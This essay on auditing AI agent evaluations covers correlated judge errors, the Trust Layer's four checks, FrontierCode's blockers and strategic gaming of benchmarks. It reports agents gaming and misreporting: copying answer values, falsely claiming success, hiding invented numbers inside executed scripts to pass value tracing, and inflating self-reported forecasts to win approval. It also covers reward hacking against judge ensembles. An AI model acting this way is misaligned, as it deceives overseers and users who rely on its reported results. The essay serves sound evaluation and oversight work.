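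Their audit is better evidence. An expert reviewed 400 of the accepted cases and overturned 12, none of them among the 100 on which all the judges had agreed. The error rate for unanimous verdicts could therefore still be as high as about 3%, but that is well below Kohli's 9.1%, even though the two panels had nearly the same effective number. The product labels were probably easier. An effective number describes how much the judges add to one another, so an evaluator still has to measure how often they are wrong.

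Neither study involved agent runs. The judges read a short text that contained all the evidence and chose one of two or three labels. A judge of an agent's work may have to follow hundreds of steps, and the deciding fact may be in a database that it can't see. The judges' errors could be more correlated in agent runs if they all believe the same confident closing message, or less correlated if each judge overlooks a different step.

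Code is somewhat closer to what agents produce. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 programs that other models had written for short programming problems, and found an effective number of 2.61. These results make it unwise to count a panel's members as separate checks on an agent, but they don't justify assuming that every panel is worth two votes.

### Programs written apart that fail together

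The concern is older than language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority result becomes the output. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong. Knight and Leveson note in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that engineers had already used two-version systems to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Sweden.

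Researchers asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were correct on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

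Supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it and said it had tested only one hypothesis, that the versions' failures are statistically independent. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show that using several versions is useless.

A repeat of the experiment with coding agents supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

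Changing the model or the language often did not stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. The task needed the smallest circle containing three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

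Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average majority vote of three programs. One very poor program accounts for more than half of that 387, so the gap between those averages overstates the improvement over a typical program. Voting removed that program's individual errors because the other two could outvote it, but it did not remove errors the programs shared. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

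Test suites and reviews can fail together for the same reasons. If two engineers write separate test suites from one unclear bug report, both suites may accept the same wrong patch. Knight and Leveson warned against running two versions of a program and assuming that the output is correct whenever the versions agree. Accepting a label because two models agree on it relies on the same assumption.

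### Why optimisation finds the shared errors

The failures so far have come from programs and answers that nobody had optimised against the checks, and optimisation makes shared errors matter more. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the average score of nine judges. An answer that fools one judge into giving 9 points too many raises the average by 1 point, while an answer that fools all nine by as much raises it by 9. Training and selection therefore favour answers that exploit errors all the judges share. Using the lowest score instead of the average removes the reward for fooling a single judge, but an answer that fools all nine still gains the full 9 points.

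Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for judges whose error on an answer is the sum of a shared part c and a separate part u. If the parts are independent and k judges vote,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / k

Adding judges reduces the effect of their separate errors but not of the error they share. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and correlated at 0.39, as in Kohli's panel. Among 100 answers, the largest error in an answer's favour would average 2.51 standard deviations with one judge, 1.70 with nine and 1.57 with an unlimited number. Among 10,000 answers, it would average 2.61 with nine judges, so searching 100 times as many answers would cancel the benefit of the eight extra judges.

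Researchers first saw this pattern with reward models, the learned graders behind the over-optimisation curves. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) trained groups of reward models and combined their scores. These ensembles reduced reward hacking, as Coste and colleagues also found in early work cited by Afrin and Shihab. The ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of a model's training) than when only the later fine-tuning differed. But they didn't eliminate reward hacking, because sometimes all the members made similar errors.

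*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, a larger ensemble brings the trained model closer to the best achievable result. The shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so four times as many would roughly halve it. This guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that all the reward models share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems using a reward from several evaluators. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

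Afrin and Shihab also used groups of judges to choose among up to 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct answer for 2.8 percentage points more problems than a single judge did on average, and it reduced inflated scores more clearly. None of five alternatives to the plain average was detectably better at selecting correct answers. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

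Disagreement between judges is a warning sign of their separate errors, but Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that every judge shares. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those for a better answer that every judge rated correctly. An evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel to tell the two apart.

### Different evidence instead of more judges

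Shu tested one such source of evidence by replacing a randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven judges | 82.4% |
| Six judges and a test run | 84.3% |
| Best single judge | 87.2% |
| Test run alone | 87.6% |

Because 80.4% of the programs were correct, accepting all of them would have done nearly as well as using the seven judges. Adding the single test run improved the panel's results, but the test run alone did better than the two combined.

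Adding the test run to the panel barely changed the effective number (2.57 instead of 2.61), so that number didn't reflect the improvement in accuracy. All of the improvement came from the 16.2% of programs on which the judges had split 4–3, because one vote can't overturn a larger majority. Accuracy on those programs rose by 11.2 percentage points.

The experiment overstates how well the test run works, because the run used some of the same tests that defined a correct program and so could never reject a correct one. On these problems, its errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' errors were with one another (0.28). Shu also simulated test results that were equally accurate but had randomly placed errors, and these improved the close votes more, by 14.6 points on average. Running the code helped mainly because it was accurate where the judges did poorly,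 and it would have helped more if its errors had been less correlated with theirs.

An evaluator who wants independent checks can vary the evidence, the method or the information each check receives. Changing only the prompt leaves most possible causes of error in place. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The gain is real but small, since all the judges still read the same product description.

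For the invoicing team, a second model that reads the same patch and bug report is likely to repeat some of the first one's mistakes. Running the patched software on last month's invoices and comparing the totals with what customers actually owed uses different evidence, so it could expose a requirement that the bug report left out. A reviewer who never sees the agent's closing message can't be misled by it. Each of these checks still has blind spots. For example, the invoice comparison would miss a fault that affects only invoice types absent from last month's data.

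### Counting joint misses

Checks can look different and still fail together, so the team has to test whether they do. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separately measures how differently programs are written, whether they fail on the same inputs, and how much reliability they gain when combined. The same distinction applies to checks.

The team can collect false passes that people have confirmed, run every check on each one and count how many escape all the checks. With 50 false passes and three checks that each catch 70%, one or two would escape all three if the checks were independent, while about ten would escape with the 20% blind spot. If the checks were independent, five or more would escape only about 1% of the time. A modest sample can therefore reveal a large blind spot, but it can't rule out a small one. Running the checks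 on known good patches measures the joint rate of false rejections in the same way.

The team needs to find these failures without relying on its checks, for example through customer complaints or engineers' careful review of randomly chosen passes. If it knows about a false pass only because one of its checks caught it, that case can't be a joint miss, and a sample of such cases would make any set of checks look perfect. The team can also plant bugs deliberately, but these cover only the faults that somebody thought of.

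When a stronger model decides which passes are false, its random errors look exactly like errors that all the judges share, as Afrin and Shihab show. They compared two reward models as possible references and found that the two agreed moderately on mathematics problems, with a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so the models tended to prefer opposite answers. Human judgments or real outcomes are a safer reference where the team can get them.

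Counting joint misses is also more reliable than calculating correlations between pairs of checks. Suppose false passes come in four equally common kinds. One kind escapes all three checks, and each of the other kinds escapes only one check, a different one for each kind. Every check then misses half of the false passes, and any two checks both miss a quarter, as they would if they were independent. The average correlation is zero and the effective number is 3. But 25% of false passes escape all three checks, twice the 12.5% that the product rule predicts.

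*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 language models all got the same question wrong. No method of choosing among their answers can get those questions right. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, estimates based on correlations between pairs of models put this rate 2.5 to 8.3 times too low.

The same records help the team decide which check to add next. In the blind-spot example, the first three checks miss 20.2% of false passes. Adding a fourth that catches 70% of false passes but has the same blind spot would lower this only to 20.0%. Adding one that catches only 40% of false passes, but also 40% of those the first three miss, would lower it to 12.1%.

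## Auditing a recorded score with several checks

The invoicing team ran its own trial, so it could choose its checks in advance. Many evaluators have only a pass already recorded by a benchmark and the files from that run. Sediqin and colleagues designed their Trust Layer for this situation. It runs four checks on each recorded score and reports the results beside the score without changing it. The layer needs the trajectory, the agent's saved output and a grader that can run again offline. One check also needs new runs of the agent.

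### The four checks in order

| Check | Input | Rule | Verdicts | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | Saved output, the grader's code, recorded score | Run the grader again and compare the results | Confirmed, contradicted, upgraded or unverified | Fixed rules, after a model has sorted the grader's conditions by severity |
| Value tracing | Trajectory, output, reference answer | Find where each answer value came from | Clean, gamed or no verdict | Fixed rules for clear cases, a model's majority vote for the rest |
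| Claim check | The agent's final message, the re-graded result | Compare a claim of success with that result | No false claim, false claim or unconfirmed | Fixed rules, then a model judges how serious a false claim is |
| Repetition | Five runs with the same settings | See whether all the scores fall in the same band | Stable or varied | A fixed rule |

Re-grading starts with the gates in the benchmark's own grader, the conditions an agent must meet to avoid a score of zero. A model sorts these gates into three kinds. *Critical* gates protect the work itself, *process* gates enforce a required method, and *administrative* gates concern packaging, such as a missing field in a file. If several gates fail, the most serious one determines the verdict. Re-grading can upgrade a recorded failure if only an administrative gate failed, the task never asked for the format that gate requires, the values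 are correct and the agent made no false claim. No run in the study met all these conditions. A recorded pass clears the check only if the second grading confirms it.

Value tracing uses the reference answer, which the agent never saw, to identify which values in the output matter. A value is *derived* if it appears in the output of a command the agent ran, and *given* if it was in the prompt or an input file. It is *typed* if the agent wrote it by hand, and *ungrounded* if it appears nowhere in the record. GPT-5.5 judges unclear cases in three votes. It first considers whether the task required the agent to compute the value at all, and a run counts as gamed only by majority vote. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) explains that this needs a separate check because a benchmark can verify that a result occurred without showing whether it depended on answer information the agent had picked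 up.

The claim check searches the agent's last message for a claim of success. It compares the claim with the re-graded result rather than the recorded score, because an incorrect recorded score could make an honest agent look dishonest. A false claim is *hard* if a concrete defect, such as a missing file, makes it false, and only hard claims fail the check.

In the repetition check, the agent attempts the task five times. The researchers exclude runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a crashed test environment. If the remaining scores fall in more than one of three bands (pass, partial and fail), the task counts as varied.

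Sediqin and colleagues call a pass *trusted* only if it clears all four checks.

### One run through all four

Suppose an agent's task in a benchmark is to calculate how much customers owed on overdue invoices at the end of June, and the right answer is £48,210. The agent writes and runs a script, saves the total to a file and reports that it has finished. The benchmark then records a pass.

The grader reads the saved file again and accepts it, so re-grading confirms the pass. The figure 48,210 appears in the output of the agent's script, so the run passes value tracing. The agent said it had succeeded, and it had, so the run also passes the claim check. The evaluator then repeats the task five times. The agent passes three times and fails twice, both times because it forgot to subtract refunds. Because the results vary, the evaluator does not trust the original pass.

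In the recorded run, the agent did the work correctly and reported it honestly, but a company that relied on it every month would get wrong totals fairly often.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced the same sequence of scores on a real task about genetic variants. That pass also failed value tracing, because the agent had copied a value from the prompt when the task required it to compute that value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned a trusted pass on a task about pricing stock options. All 60 of its answer values came from executed code or input files, and all five repeats got full marks.

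### What the checks found

The main experiment used 108 tasks from the benchmark described in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which more than 250 industry experts helped build from real professional work. Five models attempted each task once in the same harness. The researchers then reran every model on 50 of the tasks, which had produced 84 recorded passes on the first attempt. They also applied the checks to 180 recorded passes from the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard.

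| Agent or benchmark | Recorded passes | Failed re-grading | Failed value tracing | Failed claim check | Failed repetition | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All five on Agents' Last Exam | 84 | 34 | 31 | 7 | 20 | 19 (22.6%) |
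| Five models on Terminal-Bench | 180 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 68 | 76 (42.2%) |

A pass can fail several checks, so the failures in a table row can add up to more than the number of rejected passes. The 95% confidence interval for the 22.6% is 15% to 33%. The intervals for the individual models overlap, so the table doesn't establish which model is most trustworthy.

Between 18% and 46% of the 50 tasks changed band when rerun, depending on the model. The changes went in both directions, so the average score over all tasks barely moved and does not show the instability. Recorded passes tended to be the agent's better runs and recorded failures its worse ones, as one would expect if luck had partly determined the results.

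On Agents' Last Exam, re-grading left 50 of the 84 passes. Repetition reduced these to 34, and value tracing rejected another 15, leaving 19. On Terminal-Bench, re-grading left 156 of the 180 passes. Repetition reduced these to 90, and value tracing rejected another 14, leaving 76. Re-grading and repetition overlap little, since only 4 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 2 on Terminal-Bench failed both.

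The claim check rejected nothing by itself, and under the published rules it can't, because a recorded pass can contain a false claim of success only if re-grading has already found a failure. The check is useful for the rest of the runs. Across the 97 tasks whose grader could run again, the number of false claims it confirmed ranged from 17 for Opus 5 to 55 for Sonnet 4.6. A buyer would want to know about these even when the benchmark correctly marked the work as a failure.

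Little overlap between checks is a good sign only if their rejections are correct, since checks that rejected work at random would also overlap little. The evidence that rejections are correct is strongest for value tracing. The researchers read all 63 runs by Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam that value tracing had marked as gamed, and agreed with each verdict. They also agreed with all 24 on Terminal-Bench.

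Value tracing marked 4.5% to 12.1% of tasks as gamed on Terminal-Bench, compared with 10.3% to 50.5% on Agents' Last Exam. The rates were lower on Terminal-Bench because many of its tasks ask for working code, which leaves fewer answer values to copy or invent. The check doesn't look for code that an agent wrote only to satisfy the tests, so the lower rates don't show that agents cheated less overall.

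### What "trusted" and "not trusted" mean

The 77% of passes on Agents' Last Exam that were counted as not trusted include passes that nobody could verify, so they were not all shown to be wrong. Of the 34 passes that failed re-grading, 11 failed because the grader gave no usable verdict offline, and 9 of the 31 that failed value tracing also had no verdict.

An evaluator can keep these cases separate. *AgentEval* (2026) uses three labels, with one for undecided cases, and reports a range. For the re-grading check, 50 of the 84 passes were confirmed, 23 contradicted and 11 undecided:

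lowest share confirmed = 50 / 84 ≈ 60%

highest share confirmed = (50 + 11) / 84 ≈ 73%

The range tells a reader how much a better record could change the result, which a single figure of 60% doesn't.

Repetition is also a demanding test. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance that all five runs agree is

0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 59%

The check would therefore classify four in ten such tasks as varied, although the agent may be good enough for work that somebody reviews. Its verdicts are also noisy. It classified 25% of Sonnet 4.6's 87 tasks as varied in one set of repeats, but 46% in a second set that used 50 of those tasks under the same settings.

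Requiring a pass to satisfy every check adds the checks' false rejections together, so I would read "not trusted" as "this pass needs more evidence before anyone relies on it".

"Trusted" also has limits, the largest being that re-grading runs the same grader again. In the invoicing trial, the test suite accepted 30 of agent B's broken patches. It would accept all 30 a second time, and if B produced similar patches on every attempt, they would pass the repetition check too. The Trust Layer is therefore poor at detecting errors in the grader itself, although it can detect a score that the grader doesn't support.

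Value tracing can miss a fabricated value if executed code writes it. To measure this, the researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that the check had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs when the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when executed code wrote it. An agent can therefore invent a number, put it in a script, run the script and appear to have computed it.

*RECLAIM* (2026) uses a more flexible method to check agents that try to reproduce machine-learning papers. A model traces each reported number to the run that produced it and can write its own scripts to recalculate results from the saved files. Its verdicts matched those of human graders with an F1 score of 0.82. The method might catch some invented values that fixed rules miss, but it relies more on the model's judgement.

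The repetition rule allowed one trusted pass that the repeats contradicted. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a recorded score of 1.0 on a task, but all five repeats scored 0. The task still counted as stable because the repeats agreed with one another. Evaluators who copy the method should also require the repeats to match the recorded band, which would reduce the trusted passes here from 19 to 18.

### FrontierCode's blockers

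The Trust Layer adds its checks after the benchmark has finished, but a benchmark can also build gates into its grading, as FrontierCode does for code. Its developer, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own models, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and set the criteria for accepting a patch. They divided the criteria into *blockers*, which a patch must meet to be accepted, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that each result is an average over five runs, and that this version also gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet.

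The graders use several kinds of evidence. Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. A third limits which files the agent may change. A model can adapt the tests to fit the agent's code before they run, so that the graders don't reject a good patch over a function name. Language models also review qualities that tests can't measure, such as style.

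Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries a deliberately bad solution to look for false passes, then a valid solution different from the reference to look for false rejections. This tests more than running the reference solution alone, but the author may not think of the shortcuts an agent would find.

Blockers can cover maintainability as well as correctness. One task asks for a function that prints warnings. Cognition reports that Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program behaves correctly, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer may well insist on this requirement, but a buyer who wants only a working program would count the failure as a false rejection.

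Keeping a graded score beside the pass/fail gates preserves information that the gates discard. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. On ALE-Bench, the top ten agents tie if they are judged only on whether they beat the median human, but their contest scores still separate them.

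But FrontierCode's score mixes two quantities:

average score = share of patches that pass every blocker × average quality of those patches

An agent that passes the blockers on 60% of tasks with an average quality of 0.75 gets the same 45% score as one that passes on 50% with an average quality of 0.9. A team that reviews patches lightly may prefer the first agent, while a team that has to maintain the code for years may prefer the second. Cognition also reports the pass rate, so readers should look at it alongside the score.

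A change of standard can affect models very differently. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks, drew them from more projects and added 43% more blockers:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |

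Seven weeks earlier, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had presented the 50.0% as its headline result. On the new version, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared. Cognition published a result that hurt its own product, which counts in its favour. The drop doesn't show that the first version favoured SWE-2, because the tasks and the blockers changed together. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

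### Closed-loop evaluation

FrontierCode and the Trust Layer both apply rules fixed in advance, and those rules can be wrong. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, describe a procedure that tests and revises its own rules. They tried it on 8,537 exchanges between 1,136 real users and SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team operates.

In this procedure, models or simple programs record small yes-or-no facts, each with a pointer to the evidence, such as whether an answer reached the user or whether a report contradicts itself. Fixed rules then compute every conclusion from these facts. The team can trace a disputed result to the fact or rule behind it, and can recompute old results if a rule changes.

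Ren and Ahn report seven components separately instead of averaging them. The components assess whether the agent ran properly, the quality of its answers, the user's experience, later outcomes, compliance with its instructions, the evidence, and the evaluators. In a sample of 107 conversations, at least one component flagged 55. The check for technical failures flagged only 6, so a company that monitored only crashes and errors would have missed most of the flagged conversations. The user-experience component was the only one to flag 27 of the 55.

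The researchers also found mistakes in their own evaluation. To save money, they had first shown the judges only the beginning and end of long reports, about 6% of the text. Judges rated 90% of a set of 20 reports free of contradictions when they saw only these excerpts, but 5% when they saw the full text. A separate rule searched for the Chinese word for "human", but 87% of its matches were part of the word for "artificial intelligence".

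A third correction changed how the researchers counted users who returned within seven days. Users had returned more often after a failed session (79.1%) than after a successful one (60.4%), apparently because many came back to repeat their request. When the researchers stopped counting these repeat requests, the return rate was 47.5% after failed sessions and 55.7% after successful ones. They acknowledge that part of this reversal was guaranteed, because the new definition excludes the kind of return that follows failures.

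Ren and Ahn had two models collect facts independently and kept only those for which Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, reached 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Ren and Ahn dropped judgements about whether the agent had overclaimed because their kappa was only 0.21, with one model flagging 53 cases and the other 15. Computing the user's experience from small facts gave a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.63 when the models judged it directly.

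The two models, both from Anthropic, could still agree on a wrong judgement. Ren and Ahn say the next step is a set of human judgements. They had not yet tested the procedure on a real release of the agent. The corrections are good evidence that evaluators should audit their own rules, but they don't show that this loop leads to a better agent.

### Adding checks on a small budget

A team with little money can take the most useful parts of these procedures in this order:

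1. Save the trajectory, the final output and the exact version of the grader for every run. This costs almost nothing, and the team can't do the later checks without it.
2. Run the grader again on the saved outputs. This needs no new agent runs, and on Agents' Last Exam it was the check that the most passes failed.
3. Have an engineer read a random sample of passes, including the trajectories. Re-grading can't reveal a lenient test suite, and a person can look for false passes and copied answers at the same time.
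4. Repeat some of the tasks. To compare two agents, the team should repeat the same random selection with both.
5. Automate value tracing and add model judges once there are too many trajectories for people to read.

The order of the last three steps depends on the kind of answer being checked. If the answers are figures that an agent could copy or make up, tracing should come first. If they are programs graded by tests, repetition is likely to find more, as it did on Terminal-Bench.

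The team can do fewer reruns by repeating only the tasks the agent passed and stopping on each task as soon as one run fails. This is enough to find unreliable passes, but it can't correct the agent's average score because the failed tasks aren't rerun. The team can also search the final messages of failed runs for phrases such as "all tests pass", which takes little effort and would give a rough count of false claims.

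### What to publish beside the score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should contain the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. He applies the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, it published its findings but did not identify the flawed tasks, so others couldn't recalculate the scores.

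Zhu and colleagues found that, for 80% of the benchmarks they assessed, the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design.

For agent B, the invoicing team could publish the following. The figures for repetition and false claims are new to the example.

| Item | Entry for agent B |
|---|---|
| Score and setting | 120 passes on 200 tasks (60%), with the model, harness, instructions, date and cost |
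| Grader errors | 30 of the 120 passes were wrong, and 10 of the 80 failures were correct |
| Source of the answers | 2 of the 90 correct passes copied an old fix |
| Repetition | 78 passes succeeded in four more runs, 38 failed at least once and 4 could not be repeated |
| False claims | The agent reported success in 22 of the 70 confirmed failures |
| Known flaws | The list of faulty tasks, and the score without them |
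| Interests | Who ran the test, who paid for it and who sells the agent |
| Records | Trajectories, outputs and grader code, or the reason for withholding them |

The table lists separately the four passes that the team could not repeat, so readers can decide how to count them. The entry on interests matters most when a company tests its own product.

A judge's verdict can depend on how detailed the records are. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), removing the screenshots from the evidence reversed 12 verdicts by one model judge and 13 by another, and roughly halved the number of wrongly rejected runs that either judge detected. The paper recommends publishing screenshots together with the agent's actions, tool results and timestamps. The invoicing team's trajectories contain customers' payment details, so the team could publish the counts and let an outside auditor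 inspect the trajectories in confidence.

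## Keeping checks informative once they are known

Developers can also learn from an audit trail which checks their next agent will face. Suppose the invoicing team shows agent B's developer a check that flags 21 of B's 30 false passes and misses the other 9. The developer then trains B until the check flags nothing. The check gives this same result whether B has learned to fix those 21 bugs properly, which leaves 9 false passes, or to write bad patches of the kind the check misses, which leaves all 30.

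Selection has a similar effect, because a developer who keeps the version a check flags least may be keeping the one whose faults the check can't detect. An agent may also recognise a check during a run and change its behaviour. Even a good set of checks therefore becomes less informative with use.

### How a bonus can backfire

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure what a worker produces. They answered that most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. Critics of paying teachers by test results likewise argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test.

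In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that nobody can. The pay is

pay = α × measured result + β

where β is the fixed wage and α sets the size of the bonus. The worker's cost depends only on the total effort, so an hour is equally tiring on either task. Up to some point people will work without a bonus, and they are happy to divide that time as the employer asks. Any positive bonus makes an hour on the measured task worth more to the worker, who then spends every hour on it.

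Suppose a contractor will maintain the invoicing software for 10 days a month at a fixed fee. The team can count the bugs he fixes but can't measure how easy he keeps the code to change. Say that each kind of work is worth the square root of the days he spends on it, since the first few days achieve the most. With a bonus for each bug, he works 12 days and spends them all on bugs:

fixed fee, 5 days on each task: √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47

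bonus, 12 days on bugs: √12 + √0 ≈ 3.46

His work is worth over a fifth less, even though he works a fifth more. Even ignoring its cost, the bonus would be worthwhile only if it led to more than 20 days of bug fixing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that when a job is worth nothing without the unmeasured work, the best contract has no bonus at all, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. But if effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured work easier, the best bonus in their model is larger.

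Some of this applies to AI developers. They have limited staff and computing power, so work on a benchmark competes with other work. They also have reasons to do some unmeasured work, for instance because they use their own agents. But training a model on one skill can improve others, which makes rewarding the measured skill less harmful than in the contractor's case. The reward for leading a benchmark also comes from customers, investors and the press rather than a single employer, so one evaluator can't reduce it much.

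A buyer can still weaken the incentive a little by using a public score to rule out poor agents and ignoring small differences among the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. The invoicing team could let an agent fix bugs that have good tests and leave software design to its engineers.

### Gaming without contamination

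*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, treats a similar problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society. Neither side knows all of these tasks, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score the tasks. The developer then builds the model with the best expected score. After that, the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the result.

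Suppose four abilities matter equally, but the evaluator has tests for only two, bug fixing and speed. If it publishes which abilities it tests, the developer can get the highest score by training for those two and neglecting security and clear explanations. This can happen without leaked questions, and the model does get better at fixing bugs, but its average over all four abilities is lower than it could have been. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can rule this out if it omits part of what matters.

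They propose that the evaluator keep the list private and draw a task at random after the developer has committed to a model. A developer that thinks security might come up then has a reason to train for it, even if the evaluator has no security test. If the developer thinks all four abilities are equally likely to come up, it trains for all four. If it guesses correctly that only two tests exist, it goes back to training for two. The mechanism therefore depends on the developer's beliefs, which an evaluator often can't observe.

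A score from one random task is also very noisy. Drawing k tasks from a large set divides the variance by about k, but it shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting harm that grows in proportion to

m / (m + N)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of relevant tasks. With 400 relevant tasks, an evaluator who reveals 8 per round reaches half the maximum after 50 rounds. One who reveals 32 per round gets there after 13.

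To offset this, the evaluator has to find out what its tests miss, for example from users' reports of failures, and add tasks to cover it. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions. The evaluator initially had tests for only four of eight skills. The harm kept growing unless the evaluator added the missing tasks, in which case it peaked and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating the tests slowly, which they note is how many benchmarks work by default. The simulated developer always responds in its own best interest, so the results are better evidence about incentives than about how quickly real companies would act on them.

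### When a forecast also earns permission

A known rule can also change what an agent reports about itself. Suppose a company asks an agent how likely its next action is to succeed, rewards it for accurate forecasts, and lets it act only if the forecast is high enough. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that these two uses of the forecast conflict.

The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its error. An agent that believes its chance of success is p but reports r expects a penalty (p − r)² larger than if it had reported p. Suppose the company wants to approve actions with at least a 70% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the same scale. If the company approves every report of 0.7 or more, an agent that believes its chance is 0.55 gains 0.04 by reporting 0.7 and adds only 0.0225 to its expected penalty. Any agent that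 believes its chance is between 0.5 and 0.7 also gains by exaggerating, so a report of 0.7 no longer means a 70% chance.

The company could raise the approval threshold to 0.9. Exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 carries a penalty of exactly 0.04, so only agents whose true estimate is at least 0.7 would find it worthwhile. Their reports would often be inflated, but the approvals would be right. The company can set this threshold only if it knows how much approval is worth to the agent, which is hard to establish for a language model.

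### Private tasks and fresh tasks

Keeping tasks private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it prevents outsiders from finding faulty tests. Auditors could examine SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks were public. If they had been private, buyers might still trust the scores. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

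Companies may also publish very little about their private tests. OpenAI has an internal test of how often GPT-6 Astra makes things up. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the published account of this test "doesn’t even include the number of test items".

An evaluator can partly answer this objection by letting an independent auditor inspect the tasks and by publishing each batch after replacing it. The tasks also become less private with use, because testing a model that its developer hosts sends the tasks to that developer.

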